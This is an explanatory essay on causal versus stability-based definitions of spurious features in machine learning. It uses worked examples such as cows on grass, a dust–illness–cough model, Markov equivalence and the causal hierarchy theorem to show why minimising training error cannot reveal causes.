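# Causal definitions of spurious features when the causal mechanism is unknown

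## Two ways to define a spurious feature

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that helps a model predict the right answer on its training data but that the model ought not to rely on. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network can get nearly every training picture right by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of how well image recognition carries over to unfamiliar places. It used pictures from twenty camera traps, automatic cameras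 that each watch one fixed spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera.

A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to predict, such as a column in a table, a word or the background of an image. The label is what the model has to predict, here "cow" or "camel". Almost everyone agrees that the grass in the background of the cow photographs is a spurious feature, but there are two different reasons for saying so. One is that grass does not make an animal a cow, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. The other is that the link between grass and cows is unreliable, because it can be strong in one collection of photographs and weaker in another.

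Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label but does not cause it, so changing the feature alone would not change the label. Under the stability definition, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes across a stated set of environments. An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a year, and each has its own data distribution.

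The two definitions agree about the grass but disagree about an example from Bell and Wang (2024), *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, which studies how researchers use the word "spurious". The height of the tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Raising the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious on the causal definition. But the moon's cycle is not going to change, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well, so the correlation is not spurious on the stability definition. A cause can also fail the stability definition. Drought causes poor harvests, but it does more damage where farmers have no irrigation, so its relation to the label is unstable across a set of environments that includes both irrigated and unirrigated regions.

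### The causal vocabulary

The causal definition needs a notation for "causing", which probability theory does not have. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) gives the example that ordinary probability can express how probable an illness is given a symptom, but has no formula for the fact that symptoms do not cause illnesses.

Pearl's remedy is the structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, that describes how each variable comes about from its direct causes and noise. Let Y be the severity of an illness and X the severity of a symptom. A model of the two is

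Y = U_Y
X = βY + U_X

where U_Y and U_X stand for everything else that affects the illness and the symptom, and β is the strength of the effect. The order matters. The right-hand side comes first in the world and the left-hand side follows from it. Algebra on its own loses this, because anyone can rearrange the second equation into Y = (X − U_X)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the illness. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with the problem by drawing arrows beside the equations, and the drawing is now known as a causal graph. Here it is Y → X. The variables with an arrow into Y are the causal parents of Y, or Pa(Y) for short, and the equation that produces a variable from its parents is its causal mechanism. An arrow only allows for an influence, whose size the data may settle. A missing arrow is the stronger statement, because it asserts that there is no influence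 at all.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, one deletes the equation for X, puts a constant in its place and leaves every other equation alone. The notation is do(X = x). Among people with a temperature of 39 degrees, many have an infection, so P(infection | temperature = 39) is high. Put healthy people in a hot bath until they reach 39 degrees and no more of them have an infection than before, so P(infection | do(temperature = 39)) is just the ordinary rate of infection. With this notation the causal definition becomes short. A feature X is spurious for the label Y if the two are statistically dependent and yet

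P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y) for every x and y.

Apart from chance, there are three ways a feature can correlate with a label that it does not cause. One is that the label causes the feature, as an illness causes a symptom. Such a feature is called anti-causal.

A feature and a label can also be correlated because some other variable influences both. If nobody has measured that variable, it is a hidden confounder. Bell and Wang retell a case from 2018 in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in three American hospitals, and found that it had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The hospital influenced both the token's position and the label, because technicians in different hospitals put the token in slightly different places and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others.

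The remaining way is selection, where the correlation arises from how cases got into the dataset. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently, so neither result helps predict the other. Suppose we keep only the tosses with at least one tail. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second is still equally likely to show either. The coins are now dependent, although only the rule for keeping tosses connects them. Arjovsky and colleagues put the cow example in this category because the pictures that people happened to take linked cows to pastures.

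The stability definition needs less apparatus. Write X^e and Y^e for the feature and the label in environment e. A feature is stable over a set of environments if

E[Y^e | X^e = x] = E[Y^e′ | X^e′ = x]

for every pair of environments e and e′ in the set and every value x that occurs in both, where E[...] is the average. It is spurious if the equation fails for some pair. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment in which 80% of the cow pictures show green pastures and another, from a different country, in which 90% do. Other things being equal, green is then stronger evidence for a cow in the second country than in the first, and that is enough to make it spurious. No arrow appears in the equation and no do(...), only averages that anyone can estimate from data with environment labels.

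Ordinary training uses neither causal arrows nor environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model f with the lowest average error on the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example and n is the number of examples. ERM therefore does not favour horns over grass if both reduce this error equally.

### From ratios to common causes

The word "spurious" had a narrower meaning when it entered statistics. Karl Pearson used "spurious correlation" in 1897 for a trap in working with ratios. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains it with bones. Take measurements a, b and c of three bones of the human skeleton and group them in threes entirely at random, so that no measurement has anything to do with the others in its group. The ratios a/c and b/c will correlate all the same, because they share a denominator. If v is the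 standard deviation of a measurement divided by its mean, the correlation is approximately

v_c² / √((v_a² + v_c²)(v_b² + v_c²))

which comes to 0.5 when the three measurements vary equally. There is nothing false about this correlation as a number. More data would only confirm it. The mistake would be to take it for a sign that the bones grew together.

Pearson soon met the problem outside ratios. When groups that differ from each other are mixed, two traits can be unrelated within every group and still correlate in the mixture. Pearson wrote that such a correlation "may properly be called spurious", in a passage quoted on Pearl's lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*. This is already close to explaining the correlation by a third variable, group membership. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) follows the idea through the work of Pearson and his colleague Udny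 Yule, who together developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the following century.

Simon (1954) introduced the openly causal reading in *Spurious Correlation*. Simon held that testing whether a correlation is genuine requires adding variables and equations, along with enough assumptions to determine the parameters of this wider system. The correlation is genuine if the two original variables are causally related in that system, so the verdict depends on information beyond the data on those two variables. Two years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the principle of the common cause: if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they share a cause, and the correlation disappears among cases alike in that cause. In the stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic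 Causation* also uses, low air pressure causes both the drop in a barometer's mercury and the storm that follows.

Pearl later turned this into a formal definition, which the blog post *Pearls of Causality #9* (2021) goes through step by step. X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent and two other variables exist, one that varies with X but not with Y and one that varies with Y but not with X (possibly after holding further variables fixed). In the barometer example, knocks to the instrument move the mercury but are unrelated to storms. If the mercury caused storms, the knocks would be related to storms too, so the mercury does not cause them. If the moisture of the air affects storms but is unrelated to the mercury, then storms do not move the mercury either, because otherwise moisture would be related to it. The remaining explanation is then a hidden common cause.

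The argument about the barometer relies on a causal assumption, even though this definition appears to use only statistical dependence. It assumes that if two variables are independent, neither influences the other, which rules out the case where two influences cancel exactly. This assumption is called faithfulness, and observational data alone do not establish it. The definition is therefore consistent with Pearl's inclusion of "spurious correlation" among the concepts that cannot be defined from a distribution.

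### Versions of the causal definition

Writers use at least three causal definitions of a spurious feature, and they give different results in ordinary cases.

Under the strictest definition, a feature is spurious if it is not a direct cause of the label, that is, not in Pa(Y). Something close to this follows from the mathematics of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the predictor that works in all environments uses only the causal parents of the label, and the relation between the label and its effects is the model case of a spurious correlation. Oddly, the strict definition makes the status of an indirect cause depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose that working in a mine harms the lungs only through dust. If the model includes dust, the job is not a direct cause of the damage and counts as spurious. Deleting the dust column makes the job a direct cause, even though mining still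 harms the lungs in the same way.

Another definition counts a correlation as spurious only if it arises from a common cause, selection or coincidence. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces spurious correlation this way, as a relationship that is coincidental or due to an external variable, although its formal definition a few lines later omits causation and refers to an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines a correlated, non-causal feature as one that does not cause the class, "nor vice versa", which excludes effects of the class. There is a good reason to use this definition for images. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats a picture as an effect of its labels, since the animal exists before it is photographed. In that model, every feature in the picture,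 including the animal's horns, is an effect, so all of them would be spurious if only direct causes were exempt.

The causal definition above classifies a feature by what happens to the label when someone changes the feature. It fits text well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of a short review, "the pizza was amazing". Replacing the pizza with a movie normally leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so the subject is spurious and the adjective is not. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) splits the test into whether the feature is necessary for the label (would removing it change the label?) and whether it is sufficient (would adding it produce the label?).

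The wording "would leave the label as it was" is stricter than the formula with do(...), because it applies to each individual case, while the formula compares whole distributions. For example, a treatment that cures as many people as it harms could leave the distribution of health unchanged while changing the label of nearly everyone.

The table applies the three versions to a direct cause, a remote cause, a symptom and the hospital token.

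| A feature is spurious if ... | Dust (direct cause) | Mining job (acts only through dust) | Cough (effect of the illness) | Token on the X-ray (common cause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is not a direct cause of the label | not spurious | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| only a common cause, selection or chance links it to the label | not spurious | not spurious | not spurious | spurious |
| changing it leaves the label unchanged | not spurious | not spurious | spurious | spurious |

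The cough is the most important case in practice because doctors rely on symptoms. Cough medicine does not heal the lungs, so the cough is spurious if the test is to change the feature. But the illness causes the cough, so their correlation is not a coincidence or an artefact of the hospital, and it would be strange for a diagnostic model to ignore coughs. The test itself is also ambiguous. Bell and Wang report a popular view that a correlation is causal if intervening on one of the variables changes the other, but this does not specify which variable to intervene on. The choice matters here because curing the illness stops the cough, while suppressing the cough does not cure the illness.

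The stability definition gives no fixed answer about the cough either, in this case because the answer depends on the environments. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) lists three kinds of variable that can have a stable relation to a label: its causes, its effects, and the other causes of its effects. A symptom can therefore be stable, but it can also be unstable if one hospital records it carefully and another does not.

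### A risk factor, an illness and a symptom

A model with three variables, adapted from the first example in Arjovsky and colleagues, can make these disagreements exact. Let X1 be a risk factor such as dust exposure, Y the severity of a lung illness, and X2 a score for a symptom such as coughing. Each is a deviation from its average, so zero is the normal value.

X1 = N1, where the noise N1 has variance 1
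Y = X1 + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 1
X2 = Y + N2, where N2 has variance s²

The three noise terms are independent of each other, and the causal graph is X1 → Y → X2. In the training data s² = 1. It may differ elsewhere, because s² reflects everything besides the illness that affects the cough score, such as colds, smoke, or a nurse scoring in a hurry. In the original example, the symptom's noise is the same everywhere, while the noise in the risk factor and the illness varies.

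Under do(X1 = 2), the average severity of the illness rises to 2, because Y still depends on X1 through the same equation. Under do(X2 = 2), it stays at 0, because X2 does not appear in the equation for Y. So on the causal definition, X2 (the cough) is spurious and X1 (the dust) is not. Neither is spurious on the version that reserves the word for associations due to common causes, selection or chance. The stability definition depends on which environments count. If s² is 1 in every clinic considered and nothing else varies, the cough is as stable as the dust. If a clinic with a different s² is included, cough scores relate to severity differently there, so the cough becomes spurious while the dust does not. ERM will use both features.

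The list of environments can also be very long. Arjovsky and colleagues include every environment that interventions on the variables could produce, provided that the average of the label given its parents stays the same, its variance given them stays bounded, and the graph has no loops. They state that a predictor is invariant over this whole set exactly when it uses only the causal parents of the label. The stability definition and the strictest causal definition then select the same features, but they may select different ones when the list is shorter. *Learning Causal Models Online* (2020), which tests whether a feature's relation to the target stays constant over time, therefore does not call the stable features causal, because a feature that has been stable so far may turn out to be spurious in a part of the world that nobody has explored yet.

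### What someone must know to apply each definition

The practical question is what someone must know to apply either definition to an actual dataset.

The causal definition can be applied directly by intervening, or by knowing the causal graph. Bell and Wang point out that intervening is normally not possible in machine learning, because the training data are a static snapshot of the world, and that the causal graph is almost always unknown. Only 12 of the 287 papers in their sample used causal theory to say what "spurious" means. More data of the same kind cannot solve this, because by Pearl's rule every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. With text, a person can sometimes replace the experiment by rewriting a sentence and judging whether the label still applies. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* acknowledges that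 its own definition is labor-intensive to apply, because someone has to read the altered examples.

The stability definition requires environments, which are also often missing. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST was carefully shuffled to give the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. This shuffling discards the record of what was stable from writer to writer. Researchers also have to choose the set of environments, which Bell and Wang find they rarely do explicitly. Bell and Wang note that the set cannot include all possible environments, because every correlation fails in some conceivable distribution, and so every feature would be spurious.

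Suppose someone has the columns X1, Y and X2 from one clinic, and no equations. To call the cough spurious under the causal definition, they must know from medicine, or from a trial of a cough suppressant, that the illness causes the cough and not the reverse. To call the dust non-spurious, they must know that it harms the lungs, and that the correlation is not due only to an unrecorded factor, such as poverty, that leads to both dusty jobs and bad lungs. The stability definition doesn't require this causal knowledge, but it does require records from at least one more clinic, a column that identifies which clinic each row came from, and some reason to think that the clinics differ from one another in the same ways as the places where the model will be used.

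## Why minimising training error does not reveal causes

Someone with no medical knowledge cannot rely on ordinary training to find the cause of the illness from a single clinic's dust, illness and cough columns, however many rows the clinic supplies. Dust produces the illness, but a model that predicts the illness well need not rely on dust.

### What ERM converges to

Suppose the loss is the squared error. For any model f,

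E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

where X stands for all the features together and E[Y | X] is the average label among cases with those features. There is no cross term because the residual Y − E[Y | X] is uncorrelated with every function of X. The first term on the right does not depend on f, and the second is zero only if f(X) = E[Y | X]. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM approaches E[Y | X]. The log loss, which is the usual choice for classification, leads in the same way to the conditional probabilities P(Y | X). Both quantities follow from the joint distribution of features and label, and a joint distribution has no arrows in it.

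In the lung example, let all the noise be Gaussian. The dust exposure X1 and the cough score X2 are then two readings of the severity, with noise of variance 1 and s² respectively. The best combination weights each reading by the noise variance of the other:

E[Y | X1, X2] = (s²X1 + X2) / (1 + s²)

ERM's error is s²/(1 + s²). In the training data s² = 1, so ERM gives equal weight to dust (the cause) and the cough (the symptom), and its error is 0.5. Dust alone would give an error of 1 and the cough alone 2/3, so a model limited to one feature would have a lower error with the cough, the spurious feature.

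### The same data with the arrows reversed

Now take a different model, in which X2 comes first:

X2 = M2, where the noise M2 has variance 3
Y = (2/3)X2 + M_Y, where M_Y has variance 2/3
X1 = (1/2)Y + M1, where M1 has variance 1/2

The variances of X1, Y and X2 are 1, 2 and 3, as before. The covariances also match, at 1 between X1 and Y, 2 between Y and X2, and 1 between X1 and X2. Variances and covariances fully determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce the same joint distribution. No statistical test could distinguish them, and ERM returns (X1 + X2)/2 for both. But in the new model X2 causes the illness and X1 is the symptom, so X1 is now the spurious feature under the causal definition. The new model looks absurd only because of the column names, and it would be the natural one if X2 were the exposure and X1 the cough.

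In another version, the illness causes both features. Let Y have variance 2, X1 = (1/2)Y plus noise of variance 1/2, and X2 = Y plus noise of variance 1. The joint distribution is the same again.

| Causal graph | Average Y under do(X1 = 2) | Average Y under do(X2 = 2) | Spurious under the causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X2 | 2 | 0 | X2 |
| X2 → Y → X1 | 0 | 4/3 | X1 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | 0 | 0 | X1 and X2 |

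These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Here the only one is that X1 and X2 are independent among patients who are equally ill. Data can still exclude some other graphs. If X1 and X2 were separate causes of the illness with no other link between them, they would be uncorrelated, but in this clinic they are correlated.

Another model fits the data: X2 = X1 plus noise of variance 2, and Y = (X1 + X2)/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. In this model, both features cause the illness, and the formula that ERM finds is the actual causal mechanism. The objection is that X1 and X2 are unrelated among equally ill patients only if the coefficients are tuned exactly. The faithfulness assumption rules out such tuning, but the data alone do not.

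Gaussian noise is the hardest case. When effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the shape of the distribution usually depends on the direction of an arrow. Some methods use this to infer the direction, but ERM does not. A linear least-squares fit depends only on averages, variances and covariances, which are the same whichever way the arrow points.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves how general the difficulty is. It sorts questions into three layers. Layer 1, seeing, contains quantities such as P(Y | X), and layer 2, doing, contains quantities such as P(Y | do(X)). Layer 3, imagining, contains questions about individual cases, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true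 model, if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, the distribution of the observed data would be enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions.

By the causal hierarchy theorem, the structural causal models in which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of collapsing. The measure is defined on an encoding that counts models as one if they agree on all three layers. The theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values.

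In a set of models of measure zero, the effects of interventions determine counterfactuals, but observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for a model whose variables depend on each other by constructing a rival in which a single hidden variable causes all the observed variables and none of them affects another. The rival fits the same observational data, and in it every feature that correlates with the label is spurious.

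One variable can affect another even when the two are independent in the data. Suppose each patient has two hidden fair coin flips. Doctors treat the patient if the coins match, and the patient recovers if the first coin shows heads. Treatment would also save patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but doctors never treat them because their coins do not match. In the data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are independent. If doctors treated everyone, three quarters would recover.

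A correlation can also have the opposite sign to the causal effect. In another of their examples, a symptom occurs only in people with a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors usually respond to the symptom with a drug. About 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug is not spurious under the causal definition, because changing whether people take it changes survival. ERM would still learn that taking the drug predicts survival, which is correct for prediction but harmful as a guide to treatment.

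The theorem rules out only causal inference that makes no assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observational data plus assumptions about the graph are often enough, and that faithfulness often allows researchers to recover parts of the graph. Data from several environments can determine some of the remaining arrows. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result for more general spaces of models, where substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set. Pearl (2022) distinguishes identification, which means finding an expression in terms of the data that equals the causal quantity, from estimation, which means computing that expression. In Pearl's view, machine learning excels at estimation but is almost helpless at identification.

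### The features that prediction needs

The features that matter for E[Y | X] are those in the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of Y's parents, its children and its children's other parents in the graph. Once the values of these variables are known, the other features provide no more information about Y.

Surprisingly, the best predictor also uses the other parents of Y's children. Suppose that colds also cause coughing, so that X2 = Y + X3 + N2, where X3 is the severity of a cold and is independent of dust and the lung illness. Subtracting X3 from the cough score leaves Y + N2, as before, so the best predictor at s² = 1 becomes (X1 + X2 − X3)/2. The cold neither causes the illness nor correlates with it, but its weight is as large as that of dust, and negative, because a cough is weaker evidence of the illness in someone who has a cold.

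Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that the Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that achieves the same lowest possible squared error as all the features together, and that every other set that achieves this error contains it. They assume faithfulness, some regularity of the distribution, and a single graph behind both training and test data. Only the parents in the boundary are direct causes. In the original three-column example, the boundary is {X1, X2} for all three graphs in the table, so knowing the boundary exactly would not reveal which feature was spurious.

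Dropping the columns outside the boundary can improve prediction considerably when data are limited, but not when they are unlimited, because the full table already contains the boundary. In a linear Gaussian model with n rows, p columns and noise variance σ², estimating the coefficients by least squares adds an error of σ²p/(n − p − 1). With 1,000 rows, this error is 0.67σ² for 400 columns and 0.02σ² for 20. Wan and colleagues measured the benefit on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and six prediction methods. Training on the true boundary alone reduced the typical prediction error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network and 12% for TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for LASSO, which already select features as they learn.

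Estimated boundaries were much less useful. One discovery algorithm, GES, finished fewer than 10% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Another, Grow-Shrink, got as far as 200 features. The boundaries it found there improved ridge regression on 98.9% of tasks, but TabPFN on only 37.4%. Part of the reason is that an unnecessary column adds some estimation noise, which shrinks as the data grow, while leaving out a member of the boundary adds an error that no amount of data removes. If the new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones, dropping the cough because it is spurious is the second kind of mistake and raises the error from 0.5 to 1.

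### When networks use features they do not need

A perfectly trained model uses the cough because the cough carries information that dust does not. Networks also rely on spurious features that add no information. In the cow photographs, the shape of the animal determines the label, so E[Y | X] does not depend on the grass once the shape is known. Trained networks still use the grass to predict the label.

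Earlier explanations assumed either that the stable features only partly predict the label or that the spurious ones are simpler to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) built tasks where neither was true, and empirical risk minimisation still failed. They also added coloured lines to the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, and made the colour correlate with the class only during training. A standard image network's accuracy fell from about 85% on the training distribution to about 73% when the correlation was removed.

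They identified two mechanisms in linear classifiers. One concerns the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights among all the rules that clear every training point by a fixed margin. Gradient descent tends towards it when the classes are separable. In real image data, the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of examples. Separating all the photographs by shape therefore takes large weights. It is cheaper to use the background for the majority, the cows on grass and camels on sand, and to use shape only for the few exceptions. Let r be the size of the shape weights that the exceptions require, divided by the size that all the photographs require. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight w on the background satisfies

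1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

when the background feature takes the values ±1. If r = 0.01, w is at least 0.8. If r = 0.95, it is at most about 0.05.

The other mechanism operates even if the max-margin classifier ignores the background, because real training stops after a finite time. In the first steps, all examples count about equally. If the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of them, the weight on the background grows in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps shrink this weight relative to the weight on shape, but only at a rate of 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly for larger p. One experiment isolated this effect with a dataset in which each image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with a mismatching one. The matching images were then copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying does not change the geometry of the data, yet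 networks trained on the unbalanced version relied more on the spurious feature.

Several studies of that period also attributed shortcut learning to overparameterisation, which means having more weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that it can happen without overparameterisation. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input column contained the label. A second column, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing. The other 298 columns were noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. A column with large values needs only a small weight, so the classifier used the shortcut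 for most examples and fitted the exceptions with the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that with enough noise columns and a strong enough shortcut, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the column containing the label.

One remedy is a loss that penalises margins both above and below a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the linear task, a classifier with equal margins must use only the perfect column. On image and text benchmarks, these losses did at least as well as two-stage methods that need more compute, without using labels for the spurious feature in the training data.

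This failure is very different from the problem with the lung data, because a change of loss can fix it. The new loss requires no causal knowledge because it favours a feature that determines the label. A symptom that always accompanied the illness would serve as well as a cause. In the lung data neither column determines the label, and the best possible predictor uses both.

### When ERM is enough

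Plain ERM is still the right method under some kinds of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes between training and use, but P(Y | X) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) studies this case for maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the log loss and reduces to least squares when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. The paper proves that, for a broad class of parametric models, no algorithm can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even though maximum likelihood uses no data from the new environment. The result also assumes that the model is well-specified, so that some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X). Without this assumption, maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, and in some worst cases the best method is to weight training examples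 by how common they are in the new environment relative to training.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. They may be right, but flexibility does not keep P(Y | X) constant. If we apply the lung model in a dustier region where only the distribution of X1 differs, (X1 + X2)/2 is still the best predictor. If we instead apply it in a clinic where s² is 9, its error rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while a model that used only dust would still have an error of 1.

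Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on the direction of the causal arrows. A change in how X1 arises leaves P(Y | X) unchanged if X1 causes the illness, but generally alters it if X1 is a symptom. Assuming covariate shift therefore involves making a causal assumption.

### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This at first seems to contradict the claim that minimising training error does not reveal causes. In the lung example, suppose an experimenter sets X1 to 2 in one group of people and X2 to 2 in another. If X1 → Y → X2, the average severity of the illness is 2 in the first group and 0 in the second. If the arrows are reversed, the averages are 0 and 4/3. Anyone who can get both averages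 right in either case must know which way the arrows run.

In the general theorem, an agent makes a decision whose utility depends on the environment, and it knows how the environment has changed. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable without reference to the others (for instance, by fixing it or shifting it by a constant), and random mixtures of these. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility. The proof varies the mixture of two interventions until the best decision changes, and uses the points where it changes to calculate the causal model's parameters. Real agents lose some expected utility compared with the optimum, called the regret δ. Their decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may miss weak arrows and whose error grows linearly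 in δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The result holds for almost all models, but it also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not influence the variables that determine the utility. Prediction tasks satisfy the second assumption, but most tasks that involve acting do not. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do influence those variables. The most demanding requirement is that the agent be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to imply a less complete causal model.

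ERM may still not find the causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not identify the model, an agent cannot learn it from them and therefore, by their theorem, cannot be robust in this sense. In their example, a label causes a single feature. The direction cannot be inferred from the joint distribution without further assumptions, so labelled data from one environment cannot make a learner robust to shifts in both variables. Unlabelled cases from the new environment could in principle reveal the direction.

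A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), needs only one fixed environment. If an agent pursues sequences of up to n goals, the probability P of each transition that an action can bring about can be recovered from the agent's choices. The error is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where δ is now the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an optimal agent with n = 51 and a transition of probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. But the recovered model covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, not interventions on other variables, and the transition probabilities cannot be recovered from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

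### Scaling up on passive data

The debate over whether larger models escape these limits usually uses the term causal confusion, which comes from imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. *GABRIL* (2025), which proposes a method that uses records of where the expert was looking, gives the example of a driver who brakes because of a traffic light. The car's brake light is also on in every training example of braking, so a model may learn to brake when the brake light is on. If that model drove by itself, nothing would make it start braking, because the brake light comes on only when the car brakes.

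Some researchers expect the same weakness in very large models trained on fixed collections of text and images. Suppose that 80% of coughing patients in mining towns have the lung illness, compared with 20% elsewhere, and that the records do not mention the town. A model trained on equal numbers of coughing patients from both places converges to a prediction of 50%, which is wrong in both. More records of the same kind make that estimate more precise, and changing the mixture of patients only changes the percentage. Acting on the predictions adds a further problem, because actions are interventions and the training data may contain none. The essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* says that a model of static internet data learns P(X | Y), while a system that interacts with the world needs P(X | do(A)), where A is its own action. The essay presents this as a sign that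 laboratories have been scaling the wrong thing, but still predicts that scaling will drive progress.

Critics reply that a large model can often infer the missing town from other clues, such as the patient's occupation. Defenders of the argument answer that the model cannot check such guesses without environment labels or experiments. The critics' better point is that text is not purely observational, since it includes textbooks, reports of clinical trials and people's accounts of what happened when they tried something. A model that learns to predict these texts can learn second-hand that cough medicine does not heal the lungs. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a trial report is already the product of an intervention. The two sides disagree about whether a model would apply such knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations.

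Some experiments support the critics. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a GPT model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models to play 3D video games by imitating more than 8,300 hours of human play. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks produced more causal policies. Models of up to 1.2 billion parameters showed a similar trend as size and training time increased. The paper limits its claim from the test problem to some types of causal reasoning.

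Such improvements are possible when the recordings contain cases that separate the cause from the features that accompany it. In the driving example, the traffic light is sometimes red and the driver about to brake while the brake light is still off. With enough such moments, E[Y | X] depends on the traffic light, and a larger model with more data can approximate it better. In the lung data, the competing graphs share the same E[Y | X], so learning it exactly does not reveal which feature is the cause.

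## Conditions for finding causes from several environments

The lung data from one clinic fit several causal graphs equally well. Calling the cough spurious on causal grounds therefore requires something more, such as knowledge of the graph, an experiment, an assumption about the form of the equations, or data from more clinics.

### Direct routes to the graph

If a doctor already knows the graph, applying the causal definition is easy, even when a common cause is present. Suppose that poverty leads to both dusty jobs and bad lungs, while dust itself does nothing. Half the population is poor. Of the poor, 40% are ill whatever their job, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 80% of dust workers are poor and 20% of other workers are, then 34% of dust workers are ill, against 16% of the others. The graph tells the doctor to compare people who are equally poor and then average over the whole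 population:

P(ill | do(dust)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

The figure without dust is the same, so dust is spurious here. The calculation requires a record of who is poor and a graph that omits no real arrows. If smoking were another common cause, the corrected figure could be wrong, and the table would not show the error.

A randomised experiment needs much less prior knowledge. If a random half of the patients receive a cough suppressant, poverty and smoking will be about equally common in both halves, so any difference in severity beyond chance is due to the drug. But researchers may not assign people to breathe dust, and each suspect feature needs its own trial. The treatment must also change only the feature in question. A suppressant that also reduced inflammation would make the cough look like a cause of the illness.

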